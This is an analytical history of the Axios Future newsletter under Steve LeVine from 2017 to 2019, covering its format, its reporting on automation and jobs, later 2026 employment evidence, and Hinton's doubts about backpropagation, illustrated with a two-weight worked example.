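# Axios Future under Steve LeVine: history and editorial line, 2017–2019

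## How the newsletter began, how it was written and who ran it

Axios Future was an email newsletter about artificial intelligence (AI), robotics and the changes they might bring to work, society and politics. The American news company Axios sent it free to subscribers from June 2017 to December 2021. Steve LeVine, a former foreign correspondent, founded it under the name "Future of Work" and edited it for a little over two years. Other Axios journalists then ran it until it ended.

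| Period | Name | Schedule | Main writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 to spring 2018 | Future of Work | Weekly | Steve LeVine |
| May to August 2018 | Future | Twice a week | Steve LeVine |
| September 2018 to August 2019 | Future | Five days a week | LeVine, Kaveh Waddell, Erica Pandey |
| September 2019 to early 2020 | Future | Twice a week, as announced | Waddell and Pandey |
| February 2020 to December 2021 | Future | Twice a week | Bryan Walsh |

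### Axios hires an editor

Axios was less than five months old when the newsletter launched. Jim VandeHei, Mike Allen and Roy Schwartz had left Politico, the Washington news organisation that VandeHei co-founded, to start a company aimed at political insiders and other well-placed readers. David Uberti of the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) visited their makeshift newsroom in January 2017, on the day the website went live. In CJR's *Axios aims to speak the language of the swamp* (2017), he reported that Axios had a staff of about 50, three newsletters, and launch deals with advertisers such as BP and Walmart. VandeHei told Shan Wang of Nieman Lab, a site that covers the news business, that he wanted Axios to be "a rolling R&D lab" and to keep testing new ideas. LeVine's newsletter later changed its name once and its schedule three times.

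LeVine came from the business news site Quartz, where he was Washington correspondent and wrote about energy, technology and geopolitics. According to Talking Biz News, which covers business journalism, he had spent 18 years as a foreign correspondent in the former Soviet Union, Pakistan and the Philippines. He ran a bureau for the Wall Street Journal after writing for the New York Times, the Financial Times and Newsweek. His three books covered the history of the oil rush on the Caspian Sea (*The Oil and the Glory*), the stories of six Russians (*Putin's Labyrinth*) and the international contest over lithium-ion batteries (*The Powerhouse*). He also taught security studies at Georgetown University.

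LeVine explained the new job in an email to Talking Biz News. He wrote that automation was "at least equivalent to the big stuff I've covered", by which he meant the Soviet collapse and the rise of al Qaeda. He planned to start with the science and technology of AI and robots, then move to "the cratering of jobs and incomes", and from there to the opioid crisis, the blight of cities, and political turbulence in the United States and Europe. Like a foreign correspondent, he treated the technology mostly as the cause of a social and political story, and he wrote of the lost jobs as though they were already a fact.

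In Axios's launch announcement, VandeHei recommended the newsletter to people who "lead companies or help run government", and the company named Walmart as launch sponsor. The archived announcement is dated December 2017, but Axios must have written it earlier, because it gives 4 June as the day the newsletter "will debut". The first issue is dated Sunday, 4 June 2017.

LeVine opened that issue with the question "Is this time different?", which he called the sinew of the newsletter. He meant whether new work would replace the work taken over by robots, as it had in earlier industrial upheavals. So by June he was treating the cratering he had announced in May as an open question, at least in print. He also asked readers what he was missing and gave an address for replies, and he was still inviting suggestions two years later.

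The layout had not settled yet. The lead item had no number, and the only "Why it matters" label introduced a quotation from Andrew McAfee, an automation scholar at MIT. Much of the rest came from colleagues elsewhere at Axios. Chris Matthews had interviewed the former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers, Lazaro Gamio had charted unemployment by level of schooling, and Alexi McCammond had looked into the long history of fear of inventions. The item at the bottom, "1 fun thing", came from LeVine's own visit to Carnegie Mellon University, where a professor of mechanical engineering showed him artificial limbs on which medical students could practise surgery.

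### The subject outgrows the name

By the following spring, much of "Future of Work" was about subjects other than robots. The issue of 4 April 2018 led with the American jobs that would be lost in a tariff war between the United States and China. LeVine followed it with items on automation and low pay, 24 scholars whom Canada had recruited from abroad, a wave of teachers' strikes, and the vulnerability of Amazon and Tesla to President Trump's quarrels. Most of these items still concerned jobs and wages, but only one mentioned robots. In the issue of 18 April, LeVine returned to robots for the lead item, on the prospect of a popular revolt against them, but two other items covered Chinese technology companies and a Pacific trade pact.

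In that issue he was still inviting people to sign up for "the Future of Work". On 7 May the journalism institute Poynter (2018) noted in its daily media roundup that Axios was expanding LeVine's weekly newsletter to twice a week. On 9 May LeVine thanked subscribers to the "newly expanded, twice-weekly Future newsletter". The name therefore changed between 18 April and 9 May 2018. The headings in the Axios archive don't show the change, because Axios has put the later name on every issue, including the first.

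The second weekly issue came out on Sundays, so the issue of 20 May 2018 followed the Wednesday issue of 16 May. The wider title let LeVine cover subjects that would have looked odd under the old one. The 16 May issue included an item on a study linking optimism to long life and a report by Alison Snyder, an Axios science journalist, on a plan to send a library to the Moon. It also included a long reply from a reader, Sree Ramaswamy of the consultancy McKinsey, who thought an earlier item on lost factory jobs had made too little of the differences between industries. Ramaswamy wrote that Chinese competition had badly hurt clothing and appliance makers but had played very little part in the troubles of American car makers.

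### Smart Brevity in one issue

Axios calls its house style Smart Brevity. Its writers use short items, bullet points, and standard bold phrases that show what kind of sentence follows. The 9 May 2018 issue, in which LeVine greeted subscribers to the expanded newsletter, is a fair example.

The issue has six numbered items. The lead, labelled "1 big thing" as in other Axios newsletters, is about China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of ports, railways and pipelines across some 65 countries. It opens with a two-sentence thesis that the United States and Europe are resisting China's bid to set the rules of world trade, and that historical precedent is against them. A paragraph marked "Quick take" then gives the background in just under sixty words, followed by "Why it matters" and three bullets. In the first bullet, LeVine judges that the initiative's critics are right and that China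 is preparing to project power through commerce, as the Greeks, Mongols, British and Americans did. The other two quote a historian at Georgetown and an analyst at a Washington think tank. The item ends with a "Go deeper" link to a longer version on the website.

The second item is about Chinese graduates who go home from foreign universities and struggle to find work. Its signposts are "What's going on" and "By the numbers", with a long quotation from an unnamed returnee between them. The third is about falling birth rates. South Korea had spent about $70 billion over a decade on incentives to have children, without success, and LeVine quoted a forecast that the number of children in the world would peak in 2057. He brought up robots only at the end, under "Be smart", saying that ageing countries have a reason to welcome them because they can make up for a shortage of workers.

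LeVine dropped the bullets and bold labels for the fourth item and wrote it in four short paragraphs. It described how Garry Kasparov, the former chess champion, had compared self-driving cars to lifts, which most people would not ride without an operator until the operators went on strike in 1945. The fifth item, "Worthy of your time", was a reading list with six links, five of them to other publications. (The heading plays on the company's name, which is Greek for "worthy".) The last item, "1 oddly warm thing", was about a champion cage fighter who wanted her sport to be more civil. Two of the issue's six items came from a Wall Street Journal festival in New York, where she and Kasparov had both spoken the day before.

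The item on Kasparov and cars is the only full one about automation. Two others cover China and one covers demography. The only news of AI research is a link to a Guardian report on a DeepMind program that had mastered a maze. This was still recognisably the newsletter LeVine had described to Talking Biz News, but he was now giving most of the space to technology's supposed effects on geopolitics and society, and could write several items without mentioning the technology itself.

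VandeHei justified this style by saying that readers lack time. He told CJR in 2017 that Smart Brevity "gets rid of all the shit that's distracting", and he argued in *There is no "peak newsletter"*, a short prediction for Nieman Lab, that nothing serves busy readers better than a well-made newsletter. A consultancy that advises clients on newsletters tried to measure the style in an admiring article on the technology site HackerNoon. It looked at more than 1,300 Axios newsletters sent between October 2017 and June 2018 by a dozen writers, including LeVine. "Why it matters" appeared 2,150 times. The text after the most common signposts ran to about 60 words, but a whole newsletter averaged around 1,500, which the consultancy compared to three blog posts.

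Other journalists disliked the style, and some made fun of it. In a later article, CJR remarked that the distracting material was apparently "paragraphs and complex sentences", and cited Ashley Feinberg of HuffPost, who complained of a "horse race sensibility". More criticism followed in 2022, when the founders published the book *Smart Brevity*. Timothy Noah wrote in The New Republic that the abbreviated style made news "harder rather than easier to understand" than ordinary prose did, and that the "before" versions in the book's own before-and-after examples were better. Colin Dickey, reviewing the book, also for The New Republic, blamed its faults on putting saving time above every other aim. The newsletter Tedium complained in 2022 that many Axios bullets followed no "rhyme or reason", and that one piece from that morning began with a firm structure but lost it about halfway down.

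These critics were writing about Axios at large, most of them several years after LeVine's first issues, but their points can be tested against the issue of 9 May. Tedium's criticism fits the lead well. The second bullet there begins with "And" and the third with "Yet", so the three read as one continuous paragraph. It fits the item on birth rates less well, because each of the first three bullets has its own label and fact and can be read alone. Noah's objection also has some force. LeVine mentioned Made in China 2025, a central part of the American complaint, but explained it only as Beijing's plan "to dominate the economy of the future". Subscribers who remembered the issue of 18 April knew that the plan covered ten technologies, including AI, robotics and electric cars, but a new reader had to click through to look for these details.

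But the format also made LeVine take positions, because he had to fill in "Why it matters" and "Quick take" several times an issue. His opinions appear under labels near the top of his items and are usually easy to find.

### Five days a week

In the 12 August 2018 issue, LeVine announced that Future was "expanding in almost every way". He wrote that in its first year it had covered work, technology, business, economics, society, science, cities, geopolitics, sports and other subjects, which was a lot to fit into one or two emails a week. From 3 September there would be five. Quantum computing, demography and "the future of heat and fire" joined the list of regular subjects.

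Two reporters also joined. Kaveh Waddell, who had just spent a year reporting in Beirut, would cover AI and robotics and their effects on people and politics. He had previously covered privacy and surveillance for The Atlantic and technology policy for National Journal, according to his Axios profile (2019). Erica Pandey, who had focused on China at the Axios newsdesk, would cover e-commerce, especially Amazon and its Chinese counterpart Alibaba, and how such companies were affecting cities, economies and politics.

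Waddell influenced the newsletter immediately. He wrote the first two items of the August issue, on whether computer scientists should be responsible for harm their papers might cause, and the last, about a delivery robot he had nearly walked into in Berkeley. AI had been one of LeVine's many interests, but Waddell covered it as his main job and, because he was based in San Francisco, could meet researchers in person.

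The archived issues carry no bylines, so the only evidence of who wrote each item is in the text. LeVine wrote as "I" and marked his colleagues' work with a tag such as "Axios' Kaveh Waddell writes". An item without a tag is most likely his.

In the first daily issue, on 3 September 2018, LeVine reported that many readers had written to congratulate him but worried that they would not keep up. He promised them links every Friday to all the week's lead items. The issues were somewhat shorter than the Axios average. In the issue of 7 June 2019, LeVine gave a count of 1,077 words and named Waddell and Pandey as the rest of the Future team. Five issues of that length would still come to more than 5,000 words a week, although Axios's selling point was saving readers time.

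The experiment lasted just under a year. In the issue of 23 August 2019, LeVine told subscribers that Future would go back to two days a week from 9 September, after a holiday break. He wrote that readers had said "overwhelmingly" that "less is more" when it comes to the future.

### The handover

The same issue was LeVine's last, and 23 August 2019 was his last day at Axios. He gave no reason for leaving. He wrote that the most satisfying part of the work had been the "vigorous but always congenial" debate with readers, and he named Waddell and Pandey as his successors. In his final lead, he returned to the question about jobs that he had begun with.

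Further down he recommended two books for the end of the summer. One was *End Times* by Bryan Walsh, a former senior editor at Time magazine, about existential risks, dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently wreck civilisation. LeVine singled out a giant volcanic eruption and an asteroid strike. He thought Walsh was in a way "playing provocateur", since such events are improbable, but wrote that they are not invented, as an eruption some 74,000 years ago almost wiped out the human species. Six months later Walsh had LeVine's old job, though nothing in the newsletter connects the recommendation with the appointment.

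It is less certain who wrote Future in the weeks before Walsh arrived. The Axios issue of 11 January 2020 identifies the writer only as "I", sharing the lead with Alison Snyder. LeVine had left and Walsh had not started, so the writer was one of the two successors, Pandey or Waddell, and more likely Pandey. The lead was about the separation of American and Chinese science, which was close to her old beat, and the light item at the end was about imitation pork's prospects in the Chinese market. The newest stories on Waddell's profile date from December 2019, but this is weak evidence against him because the profile is dated 21 December and would not show later stories. One of the December stories, "A threat to American AI talent", is also close in subject to the January lead.

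Walsh's first issue was published on 26 February 2020. The writer introduces himself as the reader's new guide but doesn't give his name, so the identification rests on later pages. Axios's list of newsletters describes Future as written by "futurist reporter Bryan Walsh" and published on Wednesdays and Saturdays. The email version of the final issue, *Why progress matters* (2021), has Walsh's byline and refers to his first issue nearly two years before.

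Walsh began with a four-part agenda. It covered emerging technologies, with AI and biotechnology as the main examples of tools that can be used for good or harm; work; politics at home and abroad, where he thought the rise of China was the largest single factor; and climate change. Much of this would have been familiar to LeVine's readers. Walsh also took up the founding question, writing that whether this time "really is different" would depend as much on policy as on the pace of invention. But he thought fears of mass automation "likely overblown", and he organized his subjects differently. LeVine had proposed to start with the machines and trace their effects on jobs and then politics, while Walsh set out four large trends side by side, one of which, climate change, had no particular connection to robots. He gave biotechnology, which barely appeared in LeVine's plan, equal standing with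 AI, and the same issue included an item about a laboratory that was building the new coronavirus from its genetic code.

On 5 May 2020 Axios again gave the original subject its own newsletter, Axios @ Work, which covered economic and social change in the workplace. According to MediaPost's *'Axios' Creates 3 Newsletters*, the company had been developing it since late 2019 and launched it early when the pandemic sent office staff home.

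Walsh closed Future on 22 December 2021. In the final issue, he thanked Snyder, his editor, and recalled having written in his first lead that humanity could "not only survive the 21st century, but thrive in it" if it learned to control threatening technologies. That sentence is not in the archived text of his first issue, whose lead ends "But our destiny isn't written yet"; it may come from the longer version on the website. Walsh wrote that he still believed it, and that the speed with which scientists had produced Covid vaccines had persuaded him that the world needed faster innovation, despite the dangers he went on to list. Subscribers would receive another Axios newsletter, What's Next, from the new year. Pandey was already writing for it, and wrote the lead of its 22 December 2021 issue, on a boom in charitable giving.

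## Whether automation would destroy jobs

In the first issue, LeVine left open his founding question, "Is this time different?" By 2019 he was telling readers that the fate of jobs depended on what firms and governments chose to do. Throughout this period, he worried that ordinary jobs would no longer pay a middle-class wage.

### Two opinions and a six-decade lag

LeVine opened the Axios issue of 4 June 2017 with two opposing views. The SHIFT Commission, a joint project of Bloomberg and the think tank New America, had reported in May that 58% of its members thought this time was different. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen replied that America's real jobs crisis was a shortage of workers. Neither side offered much evidence. The commission's figure measured its own members' opinions and was not an estimate of job losses.

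Larry Summers told Axios that the share of American men aged 25 to 54 without a job had risen from 5% in 1968 to 15% in 2017, and he thought it might reach a third by the middle of the century. The official unemployment rate, then 4.3%, misses many of these men because it counts only people who are looking for work. Summers called automation a primary force in the hollowing-out of the middle class, but his figures don't measure how many of these men were out of work because of automation. In May 2018 LeVine ran an item suggesting that developing countries, especially China, had done more than automation to reduce American factory employment.

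LeVine wrote that working-class incomes took six decades to stabilise after the Luddites, whom he placed in the 1820s. So even if new jobs eventually replaced the old ones, he warned, "we could be on the front end of a whale of suffering". This made his founding question less decisive than it looked, because optimists could be right about the long run even if a whole generation spent its working life waiting for conditions to improve.

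LeVine and his colleagues invoked the six decades several times, rather loosely. The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, but by 2018 Axios was applying the same sixty years to American wages. The British record supports the general idea. The economic historian Robert Allen found that real wages in Britain stagnated for much of the first half of the nineteenth century while output per worker grew.

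### Bain's forecast and the turn to wages

By the spring of 2018 LeVine was writing more about pay than about the number of jobs. In *A long disruption is ahead, with low-paying jobs* (Axios, 4 April 2018), he reported that economists seemed to agree that wages were the key issue. Andrew McAfee, whom he had quoted on the shrinking middle class in his first issue, told him that America had "a job quality problem" rather than "a job quantity problem", meaning that companies were hiring, but not for the steady, decently paid work that had supported the middle class for more than half a century. McAfee said he would start to calm down when those jobs came back.

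The article's numbers came from Karen Harris, who ran the Macro Trends Group at the consultancy Bain. She forecast that automation could displace 2.5 million workers a year. Bain estimated that the move from farms to factories displaced 1.2 million a year between 1900 and 1940, after adjusting for population, and that the start of the information age displaced 800,000 a year between 1970 and 1990. Automation would therefore displace about twice as many workers a year as the first shift and three times as many as the second.

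Bain counted people who lose a job, without subtracting those who find another. American employers lay off or dismiss around 20 million people in an ordinary year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so 2.5 million more would be a serious increase but not a collapse. The harm would depend on how soon those people found work and what it paid.

Harris answered LeVine's founding question in a column for The Hill, a Washington newspaper. She saw no reason to believe that this time would "eventually" be different, but added that Bain's analysis ran only to the early 2030s. LeVine had written something similar about the Luddites.

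In the Axios issue of 16 May 2018, LeVine argued that the wage crisis had already arrived. Unemployment had fallen to 3.9%, yet the charity United Way had found that more than 40% of American households could not afford the basics of a middle-class life, such as rent, transport and child care. Two-thirds of jobs paid less than $20 an hour. These figures were good evidence of low pay but weak evidence that automation had caused it. One of his own examples counts against automation as the cause. Personal care aides earned an average of only $10.92 an hour for work that machines do badly and that, as he noted, requires empathy and many subtle skills.

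On 2 June Mike Allen devoted the whole Saturday edition of his newsletter, Axios AM (2018), to "the robot revolution", with reporting by LeVine and VandeHei. The special reused the Bain forecast and McAfee's remarks from April, but it omitted the sentence about economists agreeing on wages and took a much more alarming tone. It said that businesses would "wipe out jobs and sectors at blinding speed", and that the coming upheaval would make the crisis in manufacturing look tiny. It also called the hardship "temporary", though the next bullet reminded readers that wages had once taken six decades to recover.

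The special did raise some useful doubts, noting that robots might be very slow to take over Amazon's warehouses because nobody had worked out how to match the dexterity of the human hand. It also reported a testable prediction from Andrew Moore, the head of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, who expected long-haul truckers and call-centre workers to be among the first to lose their jobs in large numbers.

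### What a 97% risk meant

LeVine had begun to cover policy a little earlier. He led the Axios issue of 23 May 2018 with "The automation tsunami", about cities that were preparing for automation while Washington did almost nothing. Researchers had judged 338,000 workers in Indianapolis and 650,000 in Phoenix to be at high risk from automation, 35% of the workforce in each city. Women held more than half of these jobs. Arizona State University planned to brief new students on the likely job market before they chose a subject. LeVine still treated the tsunami as certain, but he now gave equal attention to how people could prepare for it.

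He also wrote that cashiers had "a 97% risk of losing their job to automation", secretaries 96% and food servers 94%. The June special called the cashiers' figure a 97% "chance". Both versions misdescribe the number. The scores match those for cashiers, secretaries and waiters in *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne. The same paper produced the famous estimate that 47% of American jobs were at high risk.

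Frey and Osborne started with 702 occupations. With the help of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 by hand according to whether computer-controlled equipment could do all of the job's tasks, given enough data. They then trained a statistical model on nine features of each occupation, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to score the full list. A score of 97% means the model assigned a 97% probability that the occupation belongs in the automatable group. Occupations scoring above 70% employed 47% of American workers.

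The 47% was the share of jobs technically susceptible to automation. Frey and Osborne suggested that these jobs could become automatable over "perhaps a decade or two", but they did not estimate how many would disappear. An employer may keep a cashier because the machine costs more, because customers dislike it or because the law requires a person. The estimate also left out any new jobs that automation might create.

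In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn challenged even the technical part, pointing out that people with the same job title do different tasks. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of being automated, for example, but about three-quarters of these clerks did group work or had face-to-face contact. Using a survey in which workers described their own tasks, Arntz and her colleagues found that 9% of jobs were highly automatable, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries.

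The task-based method is better suited to the question, because machines take over tasks before they take over whole occupations. But neither estimate is a forecast of unemployment, and both depend on what a group of experts in 2013 thought computers could do, because Arntz and her colleagues built their model on Frey and Osborne's scores.

### The World Economic Forum's seven years

In the Axios issue of 17 September 2018, LeVine reported a World Economic Forum forecast that machines would do 42% of work by 2022 and 52% by 2025, up from 29%. The Star Tribune's *Machines to handle over half workplace tasks by 2025* (2018) made clear that these were shares of working hours. LeVine opened by writing that more than half of the division of labour was "on pace to switch to machines". This overstated the change, because machines already did 29% of the work and the forecast increase was 23 percentage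 points.

The Forum had asked employers what they expected. Fortune's *The Robot Takeover Is Coming* (2018) described the research as a study of executives and specialists in 12 industries. Such people know their own investment plans but may be too confident about how quickly those plans will work.

The World Economic Forum's press release *Machines will do more tasks than humans by 2025* (2018) called the outlook for jobs positive, with 133 million new jobs expected by 2022 and 75 million displaced. LeVine used the same numbers under the headline "Unready for automation" and stressed that the new jobs would appear only if workers received an average of 101 days of retraining. Saadia Zahidi, who led the study, told Axios that "if" was the operative word. Two-thirds of the companies surveyed said they would retrain only their most skilled staff.

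LeVine's reading was the more informative because he explained what the good outcome required. In the first issue, he had asked whether entrepreneurs could keep up with the robots, but he was now asking who would pay for three months of training. Zahidi suggested that the government might step in or that companies might pool their money.

The Forum's later surveys show that its timetable was too fast. In its 2023 report, employers put the machines' share of tasks at 34%, well short of the 42% forecast for 2022. In its 2025 report, the Forum added a category for work that people and machines do together. Employers said that people did 47% of tasks mainly by themselves, machines did 22%, and the two shared 30%. The 2018 forecast for 2025 is correct only if every shared task is counted as a machine's. The Forum remained optimistic about jobs, and in 2025 it expected 170 million new jobs and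 92 million lost ones by 2030.

LeVine was more cautious about AI than about automation in general. In the Axios issue of 5 September, twelve days before the Forum item, he had described "a deceptively quiet period" in which companies and countries were building AI but its effects were not yet visible. He later said those effects would speed up in the late 2020s.

### LeVine's last word on work

In his farewell issue of 23 August 2019, LeVine wrote, "We end where we began." He recalled Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate and this time described the jobs as "vulnerable", a fairer word than those Axios had used for the cashiers. He did not mention the 9% estimate. He then reported what he called important conclusions by leading researchers, the first being that robots were so far destroying many more jobs than they were creating.

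LeVine named no study for this. The best-known evidence came from Daron Acemoglu of MIT, whom he quoted further down, and Pascual Restrepo. They compared American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007 and estimated that one more industrial robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. Their finding supports LeVine's statement for factory robots but is weak evidence about software. It is consistent with the low unemployment he described a few paragraphs later, at or below 4% for more than a year, because the rest of the economy can create jobs while robots remove some.

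LeVine also concluded that none of this was inevitable. Acemoglu told him that people argue over whether robots will destroy or create jobs and neglect "the agency we have". Businesses can invest in machines that replace workers or in ones that make them more productive, and Acemoglu thought the past showed how much depended on the choices of "firms, governments and people". LeVine compared this with globalisation, which he thought governments could have managed in a way that protected the towns it hurt.

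Acemoglu's argument is a good reply to anyone who treats a technical estimate such as the 47% as inevitable. LeVine weakened it a little by writing that "humans" could take charge, as though everyone would choose together. A company that can save money by replacing its clerks has a reason to do so whatever the effect on the country, and the clerks have no say in the decision. To make the choice a public one, governments would have to change what is profitable through taxes, research funding or labour law. LeVine did not say which of these he favoured.

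LeVine asked readers to remember, above all, that "there is no 'future of work,'" even though the newsletter he founded had carried that name for most of its first year. He meant that the upheaval was already happening, as part of a painful economic transition that had begun four decades earlier and might last for decades more. If he was right about the date, the transition started around 1979, long before the recent advances in AI, so AI could have worsened it but not started it.

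LeVine still focused on wages. He acknowledged that pay had risen faster than prices since 2015, but economists had told him they expected larger gains in such a tight job market. One explanation was that many people in part-time or gig work wanted full-time jobs. He ended the item with a suggestion from Benjamin Pring, of the technology services company Cognizant, that society should decide whether public policy ought "more or less" to require a middle-class wage. In 2017 McAfee had only described the middle class as hollowing out. Walsh, who took over the following year, also thought policy would matter a great deal, although he expected less disruption.

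### Employment evidence from 2026

ChatGPT launched in November 2022, almost a year after Future closed. Economists have since compared jobs that this kind of generative AI could do or assist with against jobs where it is less useful. Three studies published between August and October 2026 looked closely at young workers.

In the United States, Erik Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen summarised the latest version of their research in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). Brynjolfsson, who wrote *The Second Machine Age* with McAfee, and his colleagues used payroll records covering millions of workers for the full paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026). In *Generative AI*, a post for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues examined hiring on permanent contracts in France. Statistics Canada's researchers used labour force surveys, according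 to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026).

| Country | Ages | Measure | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22–25 | Employment, November 2022 to June 2026 | Down about 11% | Up about 10% |
| France | 21–29 | Permanent hires, November 2022 to March 2026 | Down 28.3% | Down 7.5% |
| Canada | 15–29 | Hiring rate, six months before November 2022 and six months before August 2026 | From 3.2% to 3% | From 4% to 3.3% |

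None of the three teams found the mass displacement that Allen and his colleagues had warned readers about in 2018. The American team found no economy-wide job losses linked to AI. The French team found no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. The Canadian team found "no broad evidence" of substantial falls in hiring or rises in job separations.

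They disagree about young workers. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues calculate that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed jobs. The shortfall was 15% a year earlier. It reflects both a fall in employment in the exposed jobs and growth in the less exposed ones, so it does not mean that a fifth of these young people lost their jobs. Most of the change came from employers hiring fewer of them.

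The French results are similar, and the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs narrows with age, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). But young people in exposed jobs were also leaving them less often. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reported that contract endings fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations and by 6% in the least exposed. Employers have fewer places to fill when fewer people leave, which may explain some of the fall in hiring.

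In Canada, the youth hiring rate fell further in jobs with little exposure to AI. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the Canadian study, said it was hard to separate the effects of AI from those of American tariffs, changes in immigration and the aftermath of the pandemic. The hiring rate in coding-intensive jobs had dropped to 1.9% from above 5% around 2020 and 2021, when companies may have hired too many people. An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), had found in January that employment generally grew regardless of a job's exposure to AI. However, the Canadian age group is wider than the others and includes many teenagers and students, so a problem confined to recent graduates could be hard to see.

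In the American evidence, which is the most detailed, the gap remains after excluding technology companies and allowing for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks after accounting for education, and it is larger in the payroll sample than in national surveys. Some of the divergence also began before generative AI was in wide use. The study concludes that it is not yet possible to say how much of the gap AI has caused. AI seems likely to have affected the hiring of some young people, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

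The exposed workers are mostly different from those Axios worried about in 2018. The French list includes translators, interpreters, journalists and business analysts, while jobs that need physical presence or human contact appear less vulnerable. Frey and Osborne had scored reporters among the safer occupations. Moore was more accurate about call centres. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) uses customer service as one of two examples of exposed occupations in which employment held steady or grew for older workers but suffered for young ones. LeVine's farewell was also more accurate than the robot special, since its list of threatened workers included investment advisers and paralegals as well as drivers and cashiers.

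Acemoglu's distinction also holds up fairly well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. Where people use it more to complement workers, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This pattern across occupations fits Acemoglu's argument, but it does not prove that a different choice of technology would have saved particular jobs.

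LeVine's emphasis on wages looks less accurate so far. In the American data, the adjustment has appeared in the number of young people employed, with little sign of it in base pay. This is closer to a problem with the number of jobs than to the problem with their quality that McAfee described. However, payroll records cover only people who have a job, so they cannot show what a graduate who failed to get one earns elsewhere.

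## How close machines were to human intelligence

Forecasts of job losses depended partly on how capable machines would become, and AI researchers disagreed about this at least as much as economists did about jobs. Between 2017 and 2019, LeVine and Waddell wrote several times about researchers who doubted that existing methods could lead to human-level AI. Such a system, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), would match people across the whole range of intellectual tasks.

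### Hinton wants to start again

In September 2017 LeVine spoke to Geoffrey Hinton at a conference in Toronto. Hinton was an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto and a researcher at Google. In 1986 he had co-written a famous paper on backpropagation, a procedure for training neural networks, which are programs built from layers of simple connected units loosely modelled on brain cells. Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, was behind most of the progress in AI by 2017, including programs that sorted photos and recognised speech.

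Hinton told LeVine that he was now "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation. "My view is throw it all away and start again," he said. On 15 September, the technology forum Slashdot reprinted part of LeVine's report on the Axios website for its readers to discuss, in *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017).

The conversation probably took place at a meeting of economists. LeVine said it happened on a Wednesday, and the programme for the National Bureau of Economic Research's 2017 conference, *Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, lists Hinton on a dinner panel in Toronto that Wednesday, 13 September. Larry Summers, whom Axios had interviewed for LeVine's first issue, spoke the same afternoon. If this was the event, LeVine found the story at a conference that dealt largely with his founding question about work.

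In 2017 engineers mostly trained networks on labelled data, meaning examples that people had already marked with the right answer. Hinton's reason was that he did not think the brain worked this way, since people clearly manage without so many labels. He wanted networks that could learn by themselves, known as unsupervised learning, and said, "I suspect that means getting rid of back-propagation." Other scientists at the conference replied that back-propagation still had a core role in AI's future. LeVine covered their reply in one sentence, without names or reasons, and went back to Hinton, who put his hopes in a graduate student "deeply suspicious of everything I have said".

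Computer scientists took the remark seriously. Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts collected its professors' reactions in *Challenging the Field* (2017). Carolina Ruiz called it "incredible" that Hinton would want to start over, but thought it had become too easy for researchers to keep working on one method. Jacob Whitehill, who taught deep learning, doubted that Hinton expected existing AI to break down, but predicted that a robot able to joke and hold involved conversations would require "a more fundamental shift away from back-propagation".

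In *What Neural Nets Really Are*, the statistician William Briggs drew the much stronger conclusion that a neural network cannot be intelligent. He argued that it only multiplies its inputs by weights, and that where the weights come from makes no difference. His argument would rule out intelligence in any machine that follows fixed rules, and it has little to do with Hinton's complaint about how networks learn.

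### Backpropagation with two weights

A weight is the strength of a connection between two units. The smallest network that shows how backpropagation works has two weights in a row. Suppose the input is 1, the first weight is 2 and the second is 0.5. The network multiplies the input by the first weight to get 2, then multiplies that by the second weight to get an output of 1. The label, or correct answer, is 2, so the output is too low by 1 and the squared error is 1.

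Backpropagation starts with the error at the output and works backwards to find each weight's gradient, the rate at which the error changes as that weight increases.

1. At the output, the gradient of the squared error is 2 × (1 − 2) = −2. The minus sign means that a higher output would reduce the error.
2. The second weight multiplies the middle value of 2, so its gradient is −2 × 2 = −4.
3. The first weight affects the output only through the second weight, 0.5, so its gradient is −2 × 0.5 × 1 = −1.

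The software then moves each weight against its gradient. With a step of 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.1 and the second by 0.4.

| | First weight | Second weight | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| After one step | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.89 | About 0.012 |

Real networks have more complicated units and repeat the procedure over many examples, but the principle is the same. Hinton explained the advantage of backpropagation in *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Martin Ford's book of interviews with AI researchers. A simpler method would be to change one weight slightly, test whether the network does better, keep or undo the change, and go on to the next weight. Backpropagation calculates the effect of changing each weight for all the weights at once, so for a network with a billion weights it is about a billion times faster.

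LeVine began his explanation, which Briggs quotes, by stating that "labels or 'weights' are used to represent a photo or voice". This confuses labels with weights. In the example, the label stayed at 2 while the weights changed. A photo enters the network as a set of input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and a trained network applies the same weights to every photo, so the weights don't represent any particular one. LeVine's next sentence, about readjusting the weights until the network makes as few errors as possible, was roughly right.

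The mistake matters because Hinton was complaining about labels. A reader who confuses labels with weights cannot see that engineers might drop the labels and still use backpropagation to adjust the weights.

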